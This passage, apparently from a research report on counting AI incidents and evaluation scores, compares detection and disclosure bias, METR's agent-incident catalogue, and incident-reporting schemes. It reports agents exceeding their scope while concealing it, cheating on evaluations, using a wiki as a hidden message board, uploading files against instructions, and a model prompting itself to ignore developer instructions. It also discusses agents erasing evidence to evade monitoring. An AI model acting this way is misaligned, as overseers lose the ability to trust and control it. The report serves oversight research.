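| Agent-hours | 1 million | 1 million |
| True incidents per 100,000 hours | 2 | 6 |
| True incidents | 20 | 60 |
| Share detected (m) | 90% | 40% |
| Share of those published (q) | 90% | 25% |
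| Published incidents | About 16 | 6 |

A publishes 2.7 times as many incidents as B, although it has only a third as many. Its detection rate is 2.25 times B's and its publication rate is 3.6 times B's, which together inflate its count by a factor of 8.1 relative to B's. If B buys a better monitoring system and detects 80% of its incidents, its published count doubles to 12, although its agents behave as before.

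*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI agents, warns of detection and reporting bias in the figures that OpenAI and Anthropic disclose. Companies that invest more in detection find more violations, and their criteria for detecting and reporting them may change over time. Detection can be weak even in a test designed to find dangerous behaviour. AISI had no purpose-built system to monitor its July evaluation in real time, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. OpenAI took about two months to discover the Medicare portal case, so any count it published before then would have omitted it.

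The chance of detection also depends on the kind of harm. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, acknowledges that it probably under-counts continuous harms such as growing dependence on a chatbot. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) gathered cases that people had posted on the social network X, in which AI systems appeared to work covertly against their users, so its sample favours striking behaviour seen by technically skilled people who are free to post about it. The paper concludes that the true rate is almost certainly higher than its data suggest, but that nobody can tell by how much without developers' internal monitoring data.

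### METR's catalogue of 44 agent incidents

As of June 2026, METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* listed 44 cases in which an AI agent took steps that were clearly against its user's intention. METR collected them for a pilot assessment of internal agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and adds new ones as it finds them. The cases came from three kinds of source, with the public documents split here by developer:

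| Source | Incidents | How METR selected them |
|---|---|---|
| METR's evaluations of models that the companies shared | 18 | The most interesting cases from a quick review of cheating |
| Anthropic's system cards | 21 | Every individual incident described in enough detail |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 | Every individual incident described in enough detail |
| Companies in the pilot, anonymously | 2 | The companies chose to share them |

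A system card is a developer's description of a model and its test results. Anthropic's cards supplied 13 incidents for Mythos Preview, 7 for Opus 4.7 and 1 for Opus 4.6.

METR could include only incidents that developers had written up in detail, so a company that covered the same conduct in one vague sentence would have added nothing to the catalogue. Ranking developers by the 24 public cases would put Anthropic last, with seven times as many incidents as OpenAI, while Google and Meta would have none. These counts mainly reflect q, and they don't show whether Anthropic's agents also behave worse. Comparisons between Anthropic's models need the same caution, since Mythos Preview's 13 incidents may partly reflect a more detailed system card.

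METR's own 18 cases have a different bias, because METR found more than 100 solutions in which a model had cheated and picked the ones that seemed most interesting. Across the whole catalogue, 25 of the 44 incidents (57%) combine overreach with deception, but interesting cases probably involve deception more often than ordinary ones. If, hypothetically, 12 of the 18 selected cases and 8 of 82 cases that METR left out involved deception, the share would be 67% in the selection and 20% among all 100.

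METR grades severity on two axes, overreach and deception. Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope, and deception covers the steps it took to avoid detection or conceal its actions. Each axis has four tiers, which METR defines by how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. The tiers range from staying within the bounds of the task, through subverting routine security or monitoring, to resisting an active human investigation or an attempt to shut the agent down.

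Claude Opus 4.7 then scores each incident within its tier. It scores overreach by how hard it would have been for a human to do the same thing, and deception by how hard it would have been to discover reliably. The incidents include seven of its own and at least 14 by other Anthropic models, so it might be lenient towards its own family or share its blind spots. Because it only scores within tiers, it cannot turn a grave incident into a trivial one, but small differences in score deserve little weight until people or another company's model have graded the same cases. METR adds that many public accounts contain very little information, which makes them harder to grade.

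The tiers are defined so that an agent in a higher tier takes more oversight to catch, which makes the most severe incidents the least likely to enter the catalogue. METR reports that no agent took effective steps to disable monitors or erase evidence from its logs, and concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 cases. However, an agent that succeeded in erasing the evidence would probably not be on the list. If there had been three such events, each with a 10% chance of being detected and published, the chance of seeing none of them would be 0.9³, or 73%. METR acknowledges that there may be much more severe incidents that companies did not catch or did not report.

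The terms of the pilot also limit comparisons between companies. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, any participant could withdraw silently before approving the release of its non-public information, and those that stayed could redact or anonymise theirs. METR also tried to avoid inviting obvious comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety. In return, it received access to the companies' most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the text in which a model reasons before it acts).

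The catalogue is good evidence that agents can do these things and that some hide it well. In five cases, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. The catalogue cannot be used to estimate a rate for any developer, because it lacks exposure data and omits incidents that never reached METR.

### What companies tell their investors

US securities law makes it possible to study disclosure separately from detection. Listed companies must report risks and events that a reasonable investor would consider important. If a public database records an incident, somebody has detected it, and a researcher can check whether the company's filings mention it.

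Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, compared incidents in the AI Incident Database with what companies disclosed in their filings. Of the database's 1,389 incidents from 2019 to 2026, they could match 307 to 21 listed US companies. The rest involved private or foreign companies, people or organisations they could not identify, or firms no longer listed. They then searched each company's annual, quarterly and current reports for the 12 months after the incident and recorded the most specific disclosure they found.

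| Most specific disclosure | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| A lawsuit or other legal consequence | 3 | 1.0% |
| A general warning about the same technology or kind of harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

An investor could identify only 7 of the 307 incidents, or 2.3% (95% interval 0.9% to 4.6%). Of the 278 general warnings, only 84 matched both the technology and the harm. The seven tended to involve formal legal action or large financial effects, such as losses of about $304 million at the property company Zillow and $478 million at General Motors' robotaxi business, Cruise.

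The keyword search could have missed some disclosures, so the researchers read every relevant filing for 40 of the other 300 incidents. They found no missed disclosures, which is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 7%. Even at that rate, companies would have disclosed only about 9% of the incidents. A larger study, *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), similarly found that companies had reported 33 of 1,901 incidents themselves, or 1.7%. Both studies use the AI Incident Database, so they are not independent.

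Neither study shows that companies broke the law. A harmful incident at a very large company may be too small to matter to investors, and Chincholikar and Chawla did not search press releases or company blogs. Their 2.3% is the value of q for one channel, among incidents that the press had already found, so it does not cover incidents that only the company knows of. Filings also miss some of the most important developers. Allmendinger and colleagues note that OpenAI does not file with the US securities regulator, yet the databases link it to more incidents than any company that files, except Alphabet.

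Their study also suggests that q varies with the kind of harm. They checked whether a company's filings mentioned the type of risk, which is a much weaker test than whether the filings reported the incident. The filings mentioned it for 67% of system failures, such as false output or security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. A count based on filings would include many crashes and chatbot errors but almost no disinformation, however common it was.

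### From 233 incidents to 362

The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). This 55% increase is too large to be due to chance if the incidents were independent. But a change in press coverage or in how the database's editors work would also change the total.

A 55% rise in recorded incidents is compatible with different underlying trends. If exposure to AI had doubled between the two years while detection, coverage and editing stayed the same, the rate per unit of exposure would have fallen by 22%. If exposure had not changed but the press had covered a 50% larger share of incidents, the true number of incidents would have risen by only about 4%.

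Reports can also lag behind events by days or months, and the database keeps adding incidents to past years. If both totals come from the same snapshot, late reports have had a year longer to reach the 2024 total, so the comparison understates the growth in recorded incidents. The number of new entries in a period is also a poor measure of how many incidents happened then, because editors may be adding older events. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025) lists identifiers 1153 to 1253 for August to October 2025, or 101 entries in three months, but an identifier shows when an incident entered the database rather than when it happened.

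*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes two corrections. The first estimates the usual delay between event and report to fill in the counts for recent months, which works if delays stay stable. The second uses Google search data to adjust for surges in public attention. This is riskier because a real increase in harm also makes people search for news about it, so the adjustment could remove part of that increase from the counts.

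The OECD's monitor also shows a sharp rise, with a peak of 435 incidents in January 2026. But both collections depend on news coverage, so a burst of media interest would raise both totals, and the monitor is only limited confirmation of the database's rise. A survey of businesses by the AI Index and McKinsey provides a check that doesn't rely on news coverage. The share of organisations that reported any AI incident was 8% in both years, but among those organisations, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. Companies that already had incidents may be having more of them, or may have become better at spotting them. The safest reading of the database's rise is that more AI incidents reached the press and the editors, which doesn't mean that AI systems became 55% more dangerous.

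### When counts are used to rank or punish

Suppose that a regulator fines developers in proportion to their published incidents, or a newspaper ranks them by that number. Developer B in the earlier example could halve its count from 6 to 3 by making its agents twice as safe. It could also do so by searching half as many logs or publishing half as many findings, either of which would be easier. A broader rule for merging incidents could have the same effect. All of these changes would reduce the fine or improve the ranking equally, so the count becomes less reliable once it is used as a target.

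Publicity may nevertheless improve safety. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research on US mines, where recorded injuries fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. The fall could come from a lower r, a lower m or a lower q. Recorded injuries also fall when managers discourage injured workers from reporting. Deaths are much harder to hide, so a parallel fall in deaths would suggest that the mines became safer. If only minor injuries had fallen, under-reporting would be a more likely explanation.

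Disclosure mandates can make disclosures more common but less informative, as happened in cybersecurity. Companies that warned investors about cyber risks used to be more likely to suffer a breach later, so the warnings were informative. Allmendinger and colleagues report that this link weakened after official guidance in 2011 led companies to include such warnings whatever their exposure. A duty to report specific events, which the United States has had for material cybersecurity incidents since 2023, leaves less room for standard phrases.

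Research in other safety-critical fields, summarised by Chincholikar and Chawla, finds that reporting incentives and the availability of confidential or non-punitive channels can strongly affect recorded incident rates. Aviation's no-blame investigations of near misses follow the same logic. When people can report mistakes without punishment, investigators learn about hazards they would otherwise have missed. The count may then rise while safety improves, and the rise would look like a failure in a league table.

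Supporters of public rankings can reply that confidential schemes give developers little reason to change. Voluntary disclosure has also been unreliable. Stanford HAI reports that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures how much AI companies disclose, rose from 37 to 58 between 2023 and 2024 but fell to 40 in 2025. Allmendinger and colleagues cite an audit that published the error gaps of several companies' AI systems, and the companies then narrowed those gaps. The auditors did the measuring themselves, so a company could not improve its result by looking less carefully for errors.

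That difference suggests that public rankings suit results that outsiders measure and incidents with an outside victim who can report what happened, as Hugging Face did. Only the developer can see near misses and internal failures, so ranking developers by count gives them a reason not to look for them. Confidential reporting is safer for these events, provided that the recipient can investigate and publish industry-wide totals. Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up* describes one such scheme, run by MITRE, to which companies can confidentially report attacks such as tampering with a model.

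A public ranking can also avoid penalizing developers for openness by grading them on it. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) assesses companies in six areas, one of which is information sharing and public messaging. A developer that publishes more incidents could in principle gain in that area what it loses in others, although the result depends on how much weight each area gets.

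### Measuring detection instead of guessing it

The most direct remedy would be for regulators to require every large developer to keep the same kinds of logs and search them for the same behaviour. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes that developers retain records of what an agent did, along with documentation of the system and its tools, and give them to investigators on request. Public databases usually lack sensitive material such as chains of thought, which can show whether an agent knew it was breaking a rule. The proposal would reduce privacy because the logs contain users' data. A shared requirement would also make developers' monitoring more alike, but the same search would still find fewer incidents at a company whose agents were better at concealing them.

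Audits can test whether the search worked. Suppose a developer has found 40 incidents in a set of logs. Auditors search the same logs without seeing the developer's list and find 30, of which 20 are also on the list. The developer had therefore found 20 of the auditors' 30, so m is about 67%, and the estimated total is

40 × 30/20 = 60.

This method, which ecologists also use to estimate animal populations, assumes that the two searches are independent. Both may miss an incident that an agent has hidden well, in which case the true total is above 60. Auditors can check for this by staging violations of varying subtlety and counting how many the developer's monitors catch.

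Random sampling of logs avoids the developer's choices, because the reviewers decide what to read. It works well for frequent behaviour. If 10 of 1,000 randomly chosen runs contain a violation, the rate is 1%, with a Wilson interval of about 0.5% to 1.8%. It is inefficient for rare events. A random sample of 10,000 of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first review would have had a 20% chance of including any of the three incidents, and reviewers would have needed about 89,000 runs for a 95% chance. They could improve their chances by sampling more heavily from risky runs, such as those with live internet access, and then weighting the results to correct for the oversampling.

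Access is the harder problem. METR's pilot let companies leave without explanation, and a developer with embarrassing logs has the most reason to leave. METR wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the assessor and the public. An auditor that depends on a company's goodwill may hesitate to press it, so audits meant for comparison need to be mandatory and funded by someone other than the developer. Auditors would also need to see the incidents that a company detected but did not publish, because q cannot be calculated without them. A common rule on what to publish would bring developers' values of q closer together. OpenAI's disclosure framework, covered in the next section, is one proposal for such a rule.

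Even imprecise estimates can be useful. In the example, dividing each published count by m × q gives estimated totals of about 20 incidents for A and 60 for B. If auditors knew only that B detects between 20% and 60% of its incidents and publishes a quarter of those it detects, its true total would lie between 40 and 120. That whole range is above A's 20, so the auditors could still conclude that B had more incidents.

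## Which shared schemes for reporting incidents exist, and what do they settle?

A shared scheme could make developers' incident counts more comparable, because a common rule would replace each company's choice of what to disclose. The schemes that existed by late 2026 mostly specify which events to report, to whom and how quickly. None specifies how many reports a given set of events should produce, and comparing totals depends on that number.

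A hypothetical case shows how much the schemes let incident counts vary. Developers X and Y each sell an AI agent with the same fault. Each agent wipes important files at three customers, one each on days 0, 8 and 20, and its developer learns of each loss the day it happens. Nobody is hurt, but each loss is severe enough to count as serious harm to property under EU law. The last row of the table below gives the number of incidents each developer could report under each scheme without breaking its rules, assuming the scheme covers the agent.

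The OECD offers a form that any country or organisation can adopt. The EU has two routes: Article 73 of the AI Act for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, and a code of practice for developers of the most capable general-purpose models. California and New York have laws on frontier models. NIST, NSA and CISA have ten voluntary practices, and OpenAI has its own disclosure framework. Recent additions include the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which dates from August 2026, and a pilot that Singapore proposed on 28 October.

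| | OECD framework | EU AI Act, Article 73 | EU code of practice | California and New York | NIST, NSA and CISA | OpenAI framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary | Law, but postponed | Voluntary way to meet a duty in force | California in force, New York from January 2027 | Voluntary | Voluntary, one company |
| Trigger | Incident or hazard | Serious incident | Serious incident, including a serious cybersecurity breach | Critical safety incident | Control incident or near miss | Misalignment that senior staff select |
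| Reporting unit | An incident or hazard, reported by anyone | An incident | An incident, with follow-up reports | An incident | An incident or near miss | A case, which may cover repeated behaviour |
| Merging rule | None | None | Optional, for similar incidents close in time | None | None | None known |
| Exposure field | Breadth of deployment (optional) | None | None | None | None | None known |
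| Severity scale | Five levels, from hazard to disaster | None, but the harm sets the deadline | None, but the harm sets the deadline | None | Each organisation's own | None known |
| Deadline | None | 2, 10 or 15 days | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | California 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk; New York 72 hours | None fixed | None known |
| Recipient | National authorities and, in future, the OECD's monitor | National market surveillance authorities | EU AI Office | State agencies | Affected parties, government, the public | The public |
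| Published totals | Planned through the monitor | Not required | Not required | California: yearly and anonymised, from 2027 | Not required | Descriptions of cases |
| Incidents X or Y could report | 1 to 3 | 1 to 3 | 1 to 3 | 0 | 0 to 3 | 0 to 3 |

### The OECD's common form

*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out 29 criteria for reporting incidents. Ten come from a pool of 88 possible questions in four existing sources: the AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor, product recall portal and AI classification system. Each of the ten appears in at least three of these sources. The paper adds 19 more to cover other important details, such as who is submitting the report.

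Anyone can fill in the form, including the developer, a user, an official or a person affected by the event. The submitter explains their relation to the event, describes what happened, attaches supporting material and chooses how the AI system was involved, for example as a direct cause or a contributing factor. They also give the severity and the type of harm. These answers and a title are the seven mandatory criteria.

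The other 22 fields are optional, including the date, the country, the name of the system and the organisation that developed or deployed it. A complete report can therefore lack the information a reader needs to identify the developer or the year, or to notice that two reports describe the same event. The free-text description may contain some of this information, but readers cannot sort thousands of records by a field if half the submitters left it blank.

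The form's closest substitute for an exposure figure is breadth of deployment, which has four bands, from a pilot project to use across several sectors or countries. "Broad" deployment means a whole sector or country, so a tool with ten thousand users and one with ten million could fall into the same band. The form also has a field for the number of people affected, but that measures the harm, not how many people used the system safely.

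X and Y could file different numbers of reports, because the OECD's definition of an incident includes a "series of events". X could file one report about the fault, while Y files three about the losses. The three customers could each file one as well, which would bring Y's total to six. The form has no field for linking one report to another.

Perset and colleagues accept some of this variation. They designed the framework to complement national rules, and they argue that differences in reporting will help policymakers understand how people in different contexts perceive incidents. That aim is sensible for a body with many member countries, but it means that a country's total partly reflects its reporting habits. The fixed answer options make individual reports easier to compare, since two submitters who both tick "economic/property" have at least used the same category. But the form allows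 more than one answer for severity, as well as "other", so a statistician would still need a rule for counting an event that a submitter marked as both an "incident" and a "serious incident".

The OECD plans to accept direct submissions to its monitor in this format and to tag the incidents it finds in the news with the same criteria. If it does, it can check how often a submission and a news report describe the same event, which would be the first real test of whether the format works for counting incidents.

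### The two European routes

Article 73 applies to the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that developed it. The procedure runs as follows:

1. The provider learns of a serious incident and looks for a causal link with its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one.
2. It notifies the market surveillance authority of the member state where the incident occurred. Sidhu and colleagues give the limits as two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for anything else.
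3. If it doesn't yet have all the facts, it can file an incomplete report and finish it later.
4. It investigates, assesses the risk and corrects the fault. Until it has informed the authority, it must not change the system in ways that could obscure the cause.
5. The authority passes the notification on to the European Commission.

The EU has postponed these duties, so sources from early 2026 that give a start date of August 2026 are out of date. According to another National Law Review article, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July moved the duties on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system. Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, so in practice no provider should have to file under it before 2 December 2027. An empty Article 73 register before then would not be evidence that AI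 systems are safe.

Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the EU AI Office without undue delay. The voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines for these reports. It uses the same limits of two, ten and 15 days and adds a five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches, such as the theft of model weights. Developers who sign the code also agree to update their report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and to file a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

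Of these schemes, only the code has anything like a rule for merging incidents. If several similar serious incidents occur within the reporting period, the developer may include them in the report on the first. Suppose X and Y both treat each loss of files as a separate incident, and the first report is due by day 15. X can add the loss on day 8 to that report, but the loss on day 20 needs its own, so X files two reports. Y reports each loss separately and files three, which the code also allows.

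The rule can also produce more reports for severe incidents than for milder ones in the same pattern. If the agents had disrupted power stations instead of destroying files, the limit would have been two days, and neither developer could have merged anything. This may suit a regulator who wants to hear about each serious disruption separately, but it makes severe incidents count for more in the total, though nobody decided they should.

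A developer also has a choice to make before the merging rule applies. The Act defines a serious incident as an "incident or malfunctioning" of a system that leads to harm. A developer could argue that one fault is one malfunction, however many customers it affects, and file a single report that it updates after each loss. Under both routes, the same three losses can therefore appear as one, two or three incidents.

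Anyone counting incidents will also have to distinguish them from the reports filed about them. Under the code, an incident that takes three months to resolve requires an initial report, at least two updates and a final report. A developer that resolves its incidents slowly would therefore look worse in a count of reports, even if it had no more incidents than its rivals.

### California and New York

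California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a developer to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Sidhu and colleagues explain that if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The report must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model. The last item helps comparison because it separates events in the laboratory from events among customers, which have different exposures.

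New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she said companies would have 72 hours to report an incident. New York has adopted California's definition of an incident, so an event that qualifies in one state should qualify in the other. A company covered by both laws will normally have to report to New York first, because New York's deadline is shorter.

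X and Y would both report zero incidents here, because nobody died or was injured and the damage was far below a catastrophe. A high threshold makes such agreement easy. For events above the threshold, neither the definition nor the contents of the report specify when two linked events count as one incident.

From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly report of anonymised and aggregated information. Outsiders will learn how many incidents the industry reported but not which companies reported them, so they will not be able to use the figures to compare developers.

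### The ten US practices

National Law Review summarises the practices published by NIST, NSA and CISA, which cover five stages of managing an incident. The last three practices concern reporting. A developer first notifies everyone whose systems its agent compromised or exploited, including third parties whose systems the agent used only to reach its final target, and shares timelines and transcripts with their security teams. It then meets any legal duty to report, for instance to CISA or the police, before voluntarily sharing information about control incidents and near misses with specialist centres at NIST and NSA. Finally, it informs the public. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* quotes the timing as "as early as feasible", where disclosure is appropriate.

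One event can therefore lead to many notices. If an agent passed through two companies to reach a third, the event would lead to three notices to victims, one or more to the authorities and a public statement. Adding up the notices would count that event at least five times.

Under the guidance, voluntary reports should concentrate on the unsanctioned actions and the explanation for them, instead of describing only which systems the agent broke into. If developers followed this, their reports would be more informative about model behaviour than ordinary cybersecurity reports. The number of reports would still vary between organisations, because each sets its own severity scores and some of the practices may apply only to incidents of a certain severity. One organisation might score the loss of a customer's files as minor and not report it, while another scores the same loss as major and reports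 it.

Two of the earlier practices may improve comparability more than the reporting stage. Developers should keep time-stamped, tamper-resistant logs from which an investigator can reconstruct what each agent did, and should check whether similar agents took part or had the same failure. With such logs, an auditor could count X's and Y's events again under a single rule, whatever the companies reported at the time.

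The other is a channel for outsiders to report incidents to the developer. Sidhu and colleagues cite research on cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. A developer without such a channel might miss many of its own incidents.

### How OpenAI decides what to disclose

OpenAI's framework followed an incident that the company had not made public. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that a swarm of OpenAI's agents hijacked the wiki earlier in the year and used it as a message board, and that the company confirmed this only after Reuters had reported it. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* adds that, according to Reuters, OpenAI's leadership had known for weeks. OpenAI had signed the EU code, but The Next Web points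 out that the incident was not clearly a security breach or a serious harm. The code's deadlines may therefore never have started.

On 16 September OpenAI published its own rules for such cases. As The Indian Express describes them, the process has three steps:

1. A researcher who finds that a model has behaved in unintended ways reports it to the company's senior safety and alignment leaders.
2. Those leaders decide whether the case needs further investigation.
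3. OpenAI informs the public, which it may do before it has finished investigating or taken steps to mitigate the behaviour.

Laws set a threshold for which events must be reported. Under OpenAI's framework, a few senior employees decide instead, and The Indian Express mentions no outside reviewer. These employees can choose a revealing case that harmed nobody, which most laws would miss. But the same event could be disclosed in one month and shelved in another, and two companies with identical frameworks might disagree about whether a case is important enough to publish. OpenAI seems aware of the problem. It calls the framework a "first step" and plans to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers, standards bodies and regulators. It is also working on a way to report such incidents to the US government.

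Along with the framework, OpenAI released six cases that it had not reported before. Three of them show how varied the unit is:

| When | What the model did | What the case covers |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | In a test of its ability to cite public data, a model could not find what it needed. It uploaded a file to a temporary hosting service and tried to cite that file. | One model in one test |
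| April 2026 | Agents had to complete a workbook together using only local files. One of them uploaded files to the public internet and sent the others a link. | A group of agents |
| August 2026 | An unreleased version of GPT-6 Astra wrote prompts to itself, telling itself to ignore the developer's instructions and take on a new persona. | The same behaviour on more than one occasion |

OpenAI counted the repeated self-prompting as one case. Counting each occurrence separately would raise the total from six to at least seven, and possibly many more, because "more than one" has no upper limit. The total of six is therefore closer to a count of kinds of misbehaviour than of events, and it cannot be compared with Anthropic's three breaches, which are counted by victim organisation.

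The delay between event and disclosure also varied, from about eleven months for the first of these cases to about one month for the last. A count of OpenAI's disclosed 2025 incidents made at the end of that year would have missed the October case. A fixed deadline would limit the delay that the company adds after it discovers an event, but would not remove the delay before discovery.

None of the three cases appears to meet the legal definitions in Europe or California, because no one reported any harm or any deception that sharply raised the risk of a catastrophe. The April case does look like a control incident under the US guidance, since the agents were explicitly told to use local files. The public learns of such events when a company volunteers them or, as with the German wiki, when journalists find out first, so a count of voluntarily disclosed cases may be incomplete.

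### Templates and the demand for common formats

Researchers have proposed forms that a future mandatory scheme could use. In a 2025 report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Dixon and Frase propose a form with five standard components: the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, the people and organisations affected, and the surrounding context. They count near misses as incidents, so their form would cover the April case.

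Sidhu and colleagues reviewed the existing frameworks and concluded that the lack of standard requirements for monitoring and reporting is a significant gap. They propose a reporting template and pair it with guidelines on monitoring, which makes sense because a shared form cannot correct for differences in detection. The paper does not specify whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, so without an added counting rule, organisations using the same template could still file different numbers of reports for the same failures.

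More than 400 people from government, industry, universities and standards bodies discussed these problems at a NIST workshop in May 2026. NIST published the results on 2 November, and its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists incident information sharing as an area for future work. According to ExecutiveGov, participants asked for consistent terms and common formats for documenting and reporting incidents. They also wanted contracts to include duties to notify customers of incidents, rights to audit and commitments to preserve evidence, because cloud providers, resellers and other suppliers may hold the technical records that a report needs.

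These are the participants' recommendations, and NIST has not yet turned them into a format. MeriTalk reports that NIST will examine how information sharing and reporting need to work for AI incidents, including how its existing guidance could handle technical evidence and the context of an incident. A common format that required the date, the model version and the identifiers of related reports would be enough to let readers remove most duplicates. The OECD's form, which has fixed answers, would be a reasonable starting point if countries made those fields mandatory.

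### Objections from companies

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) reviews nine safety-critical industries and names learning and accountability as two purposes that incident reporting can serve. Much of the dispute over confidentiality comes from the tension between them, because holding a company to account requires knowing which company was involved, while engineers elsewhere can learn from the incident without that information.

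Most schemes favour confidentiality. California exempts incident reports from its public records law. In cybersecurity, CISA can protect voluntary reports from disclosure under a programme for information about critical infrastructure, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*. That protection may not extend to AI developers, because the ten practices direct voluntary reports on control incidents to NIST and NSA, not to CISA. Confidentiality also makes developers harder to compare. A regulator could reduce this problem by publishing each company's totals while keeping the details of each incident secret, though with only a few incidents a year, readers might guess which incidents the totals refer to.

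Complaints about the reporting burden have already delayed one large scheme. A US law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), will require companies to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, proposed the detailed rule in April 2024, and many commenters wanted a narrower scope and less work. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline, and the final rule was still awaiting White House approval in November 2026. To limit the burden of reporting, the OECD makes only seven of its 29 criteria mandatory, while the EU accepts incomplete first reports. The EU's approach does less harm to comparability because the missing facts arrive later, whereas an optional field may stay empty for good.

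Companies also fear that what they write will be used against them in court. National Law Review notes that the US practices do not address legal privilege, the rule that keeps some communications with lawyers out of evidence, and advises companies to run investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate. This is sound advice for a client, but it could make reports more guarded, and a cautious lawyer would be most likely to cut the explanation of why an agent acted as it did. An alternative is to have a body that cannot punish anyone investigate instead. In September 2026 Senator Edward Markey introduced a bill for a five-member, non-regulatory board to investigate major cybersecurity incidents and emerging AI risks, ExecutiveGov reports. Such a board could apply one merging rule to every case it examined, although it would see only the largest cases.

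Duplicate filing is the objection most relevant to counting. If an agent broke into a power company with customers in Europe and the United States, its developer might have to inform the EU AI Office, California, New York and CISA, each with its own definition and deadline. SC Media's *One report, many missions*, an opinion article on cybersecurity, proposes that a company file once with CISA, which would pass the report to other agencies. The report would keep its legal protections when shared, and the company would face no extra liability for how the government shared it. CIRCIA already requires federal agencies to share the reports they receive with CISA.

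The AI Act narrows the reporting duty under Article 73 for some systems already covered by equivalent European reporting rules, such as certain medical devices. Under that article, their providers report only infringements of fundamental rights. California's law lets the state accept compliance with a comparable federal requirement in place of its own. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses "systemic risks" to cover both California's catastrophic risks and the EU's systemic risks, so that one internal assessment process serves both laws.

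None of this prevents double counting when several authorities publish totals. If California, New York and the EU each announced ten incidents, the true number could be anywhere from ten to 30. A shared identifier, which the developer would assign once and repeat in every filing, would show which reports describe the same incident with almost no extra work. CISA's new cyber reporting form, released on 9 November, includes more detailed questions about what the attacker did. The agency expects better data to help it connect activity that would otherwise look like separate incidents. CISA would then do the merging itself, and it sees reports from many companies and has less reason than any of them to prefer a low count.

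## What exactly does an evaluation score count?

Like an incident rate, an evaluation score is a fraction:

score = successes / opportunities.

A model that solves 30 of 50 tasks scores 60%. To repeat the measurement, another tester would need to know the tasks, the version of the model, the harness, the number of attempts and the budget. The tester would also need the rules for half-finished work, faulty tasks and cheating. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 102,000 public results and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce them.

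### Which tasks are in the denominator

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) presents a benchmark of 108 long computer jobs, such as filing an expense claim from emails, bank records and a written guide. The median job takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6% for that model, but on a later release of the benchmark and only on the tasks that work without internet access. There are 82 such tasks, according to *RSIAgent* (2026), which used the same release. OpenAI adds that Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 used modified tasks and grading, so at least three versions of the benchmark share one name.

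Some runs fail for technical reasons. *RSIAgent* reports one task that had no valid score because its setup failed, and counts it as zero. Counting or excluding a single failed task makes little difference. A system with 41 points scores 50.0% out of 82 tasks and 50.6% out of 81. If ten setups had failed, excluding those tasks would have raised the score to 56.9%.

A score also depends on how the evaluator treats refusals. OpenAI omitted two Claude models from three science benchmarks because the models refused most of the questions. On a health benchmark, it let Opus 5 answer whatever Fable 5.1 refused, so the score listed for Fable 5.1 includes answers from Opus 5. Counting refusals as failures would measure how useful a model is to a customer, but it would understate what the model knows.

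Faulty tasks are harder to spot. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from real software projects, with tests that check each fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 82 of them (59.4%) had tests that reject working solutions. Those 82 make up 16.4% of the whole set, so a model that fixed every bug correctly but failed all the flawed tests would score 83.6%. A model that passes 375 of the 500 problems scores 75%. If it passed none of the flawed problems, removing them would raise its score to 375/418, or 89.7%.

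Removing those 82 problems would not fully repair the benchmark. The audit looked at problems that models failed, which is where overly strict tests show up. Overly lenient tests would be among the problems that models passed. OpenAI also found signs that models had seen some of the problems during training.

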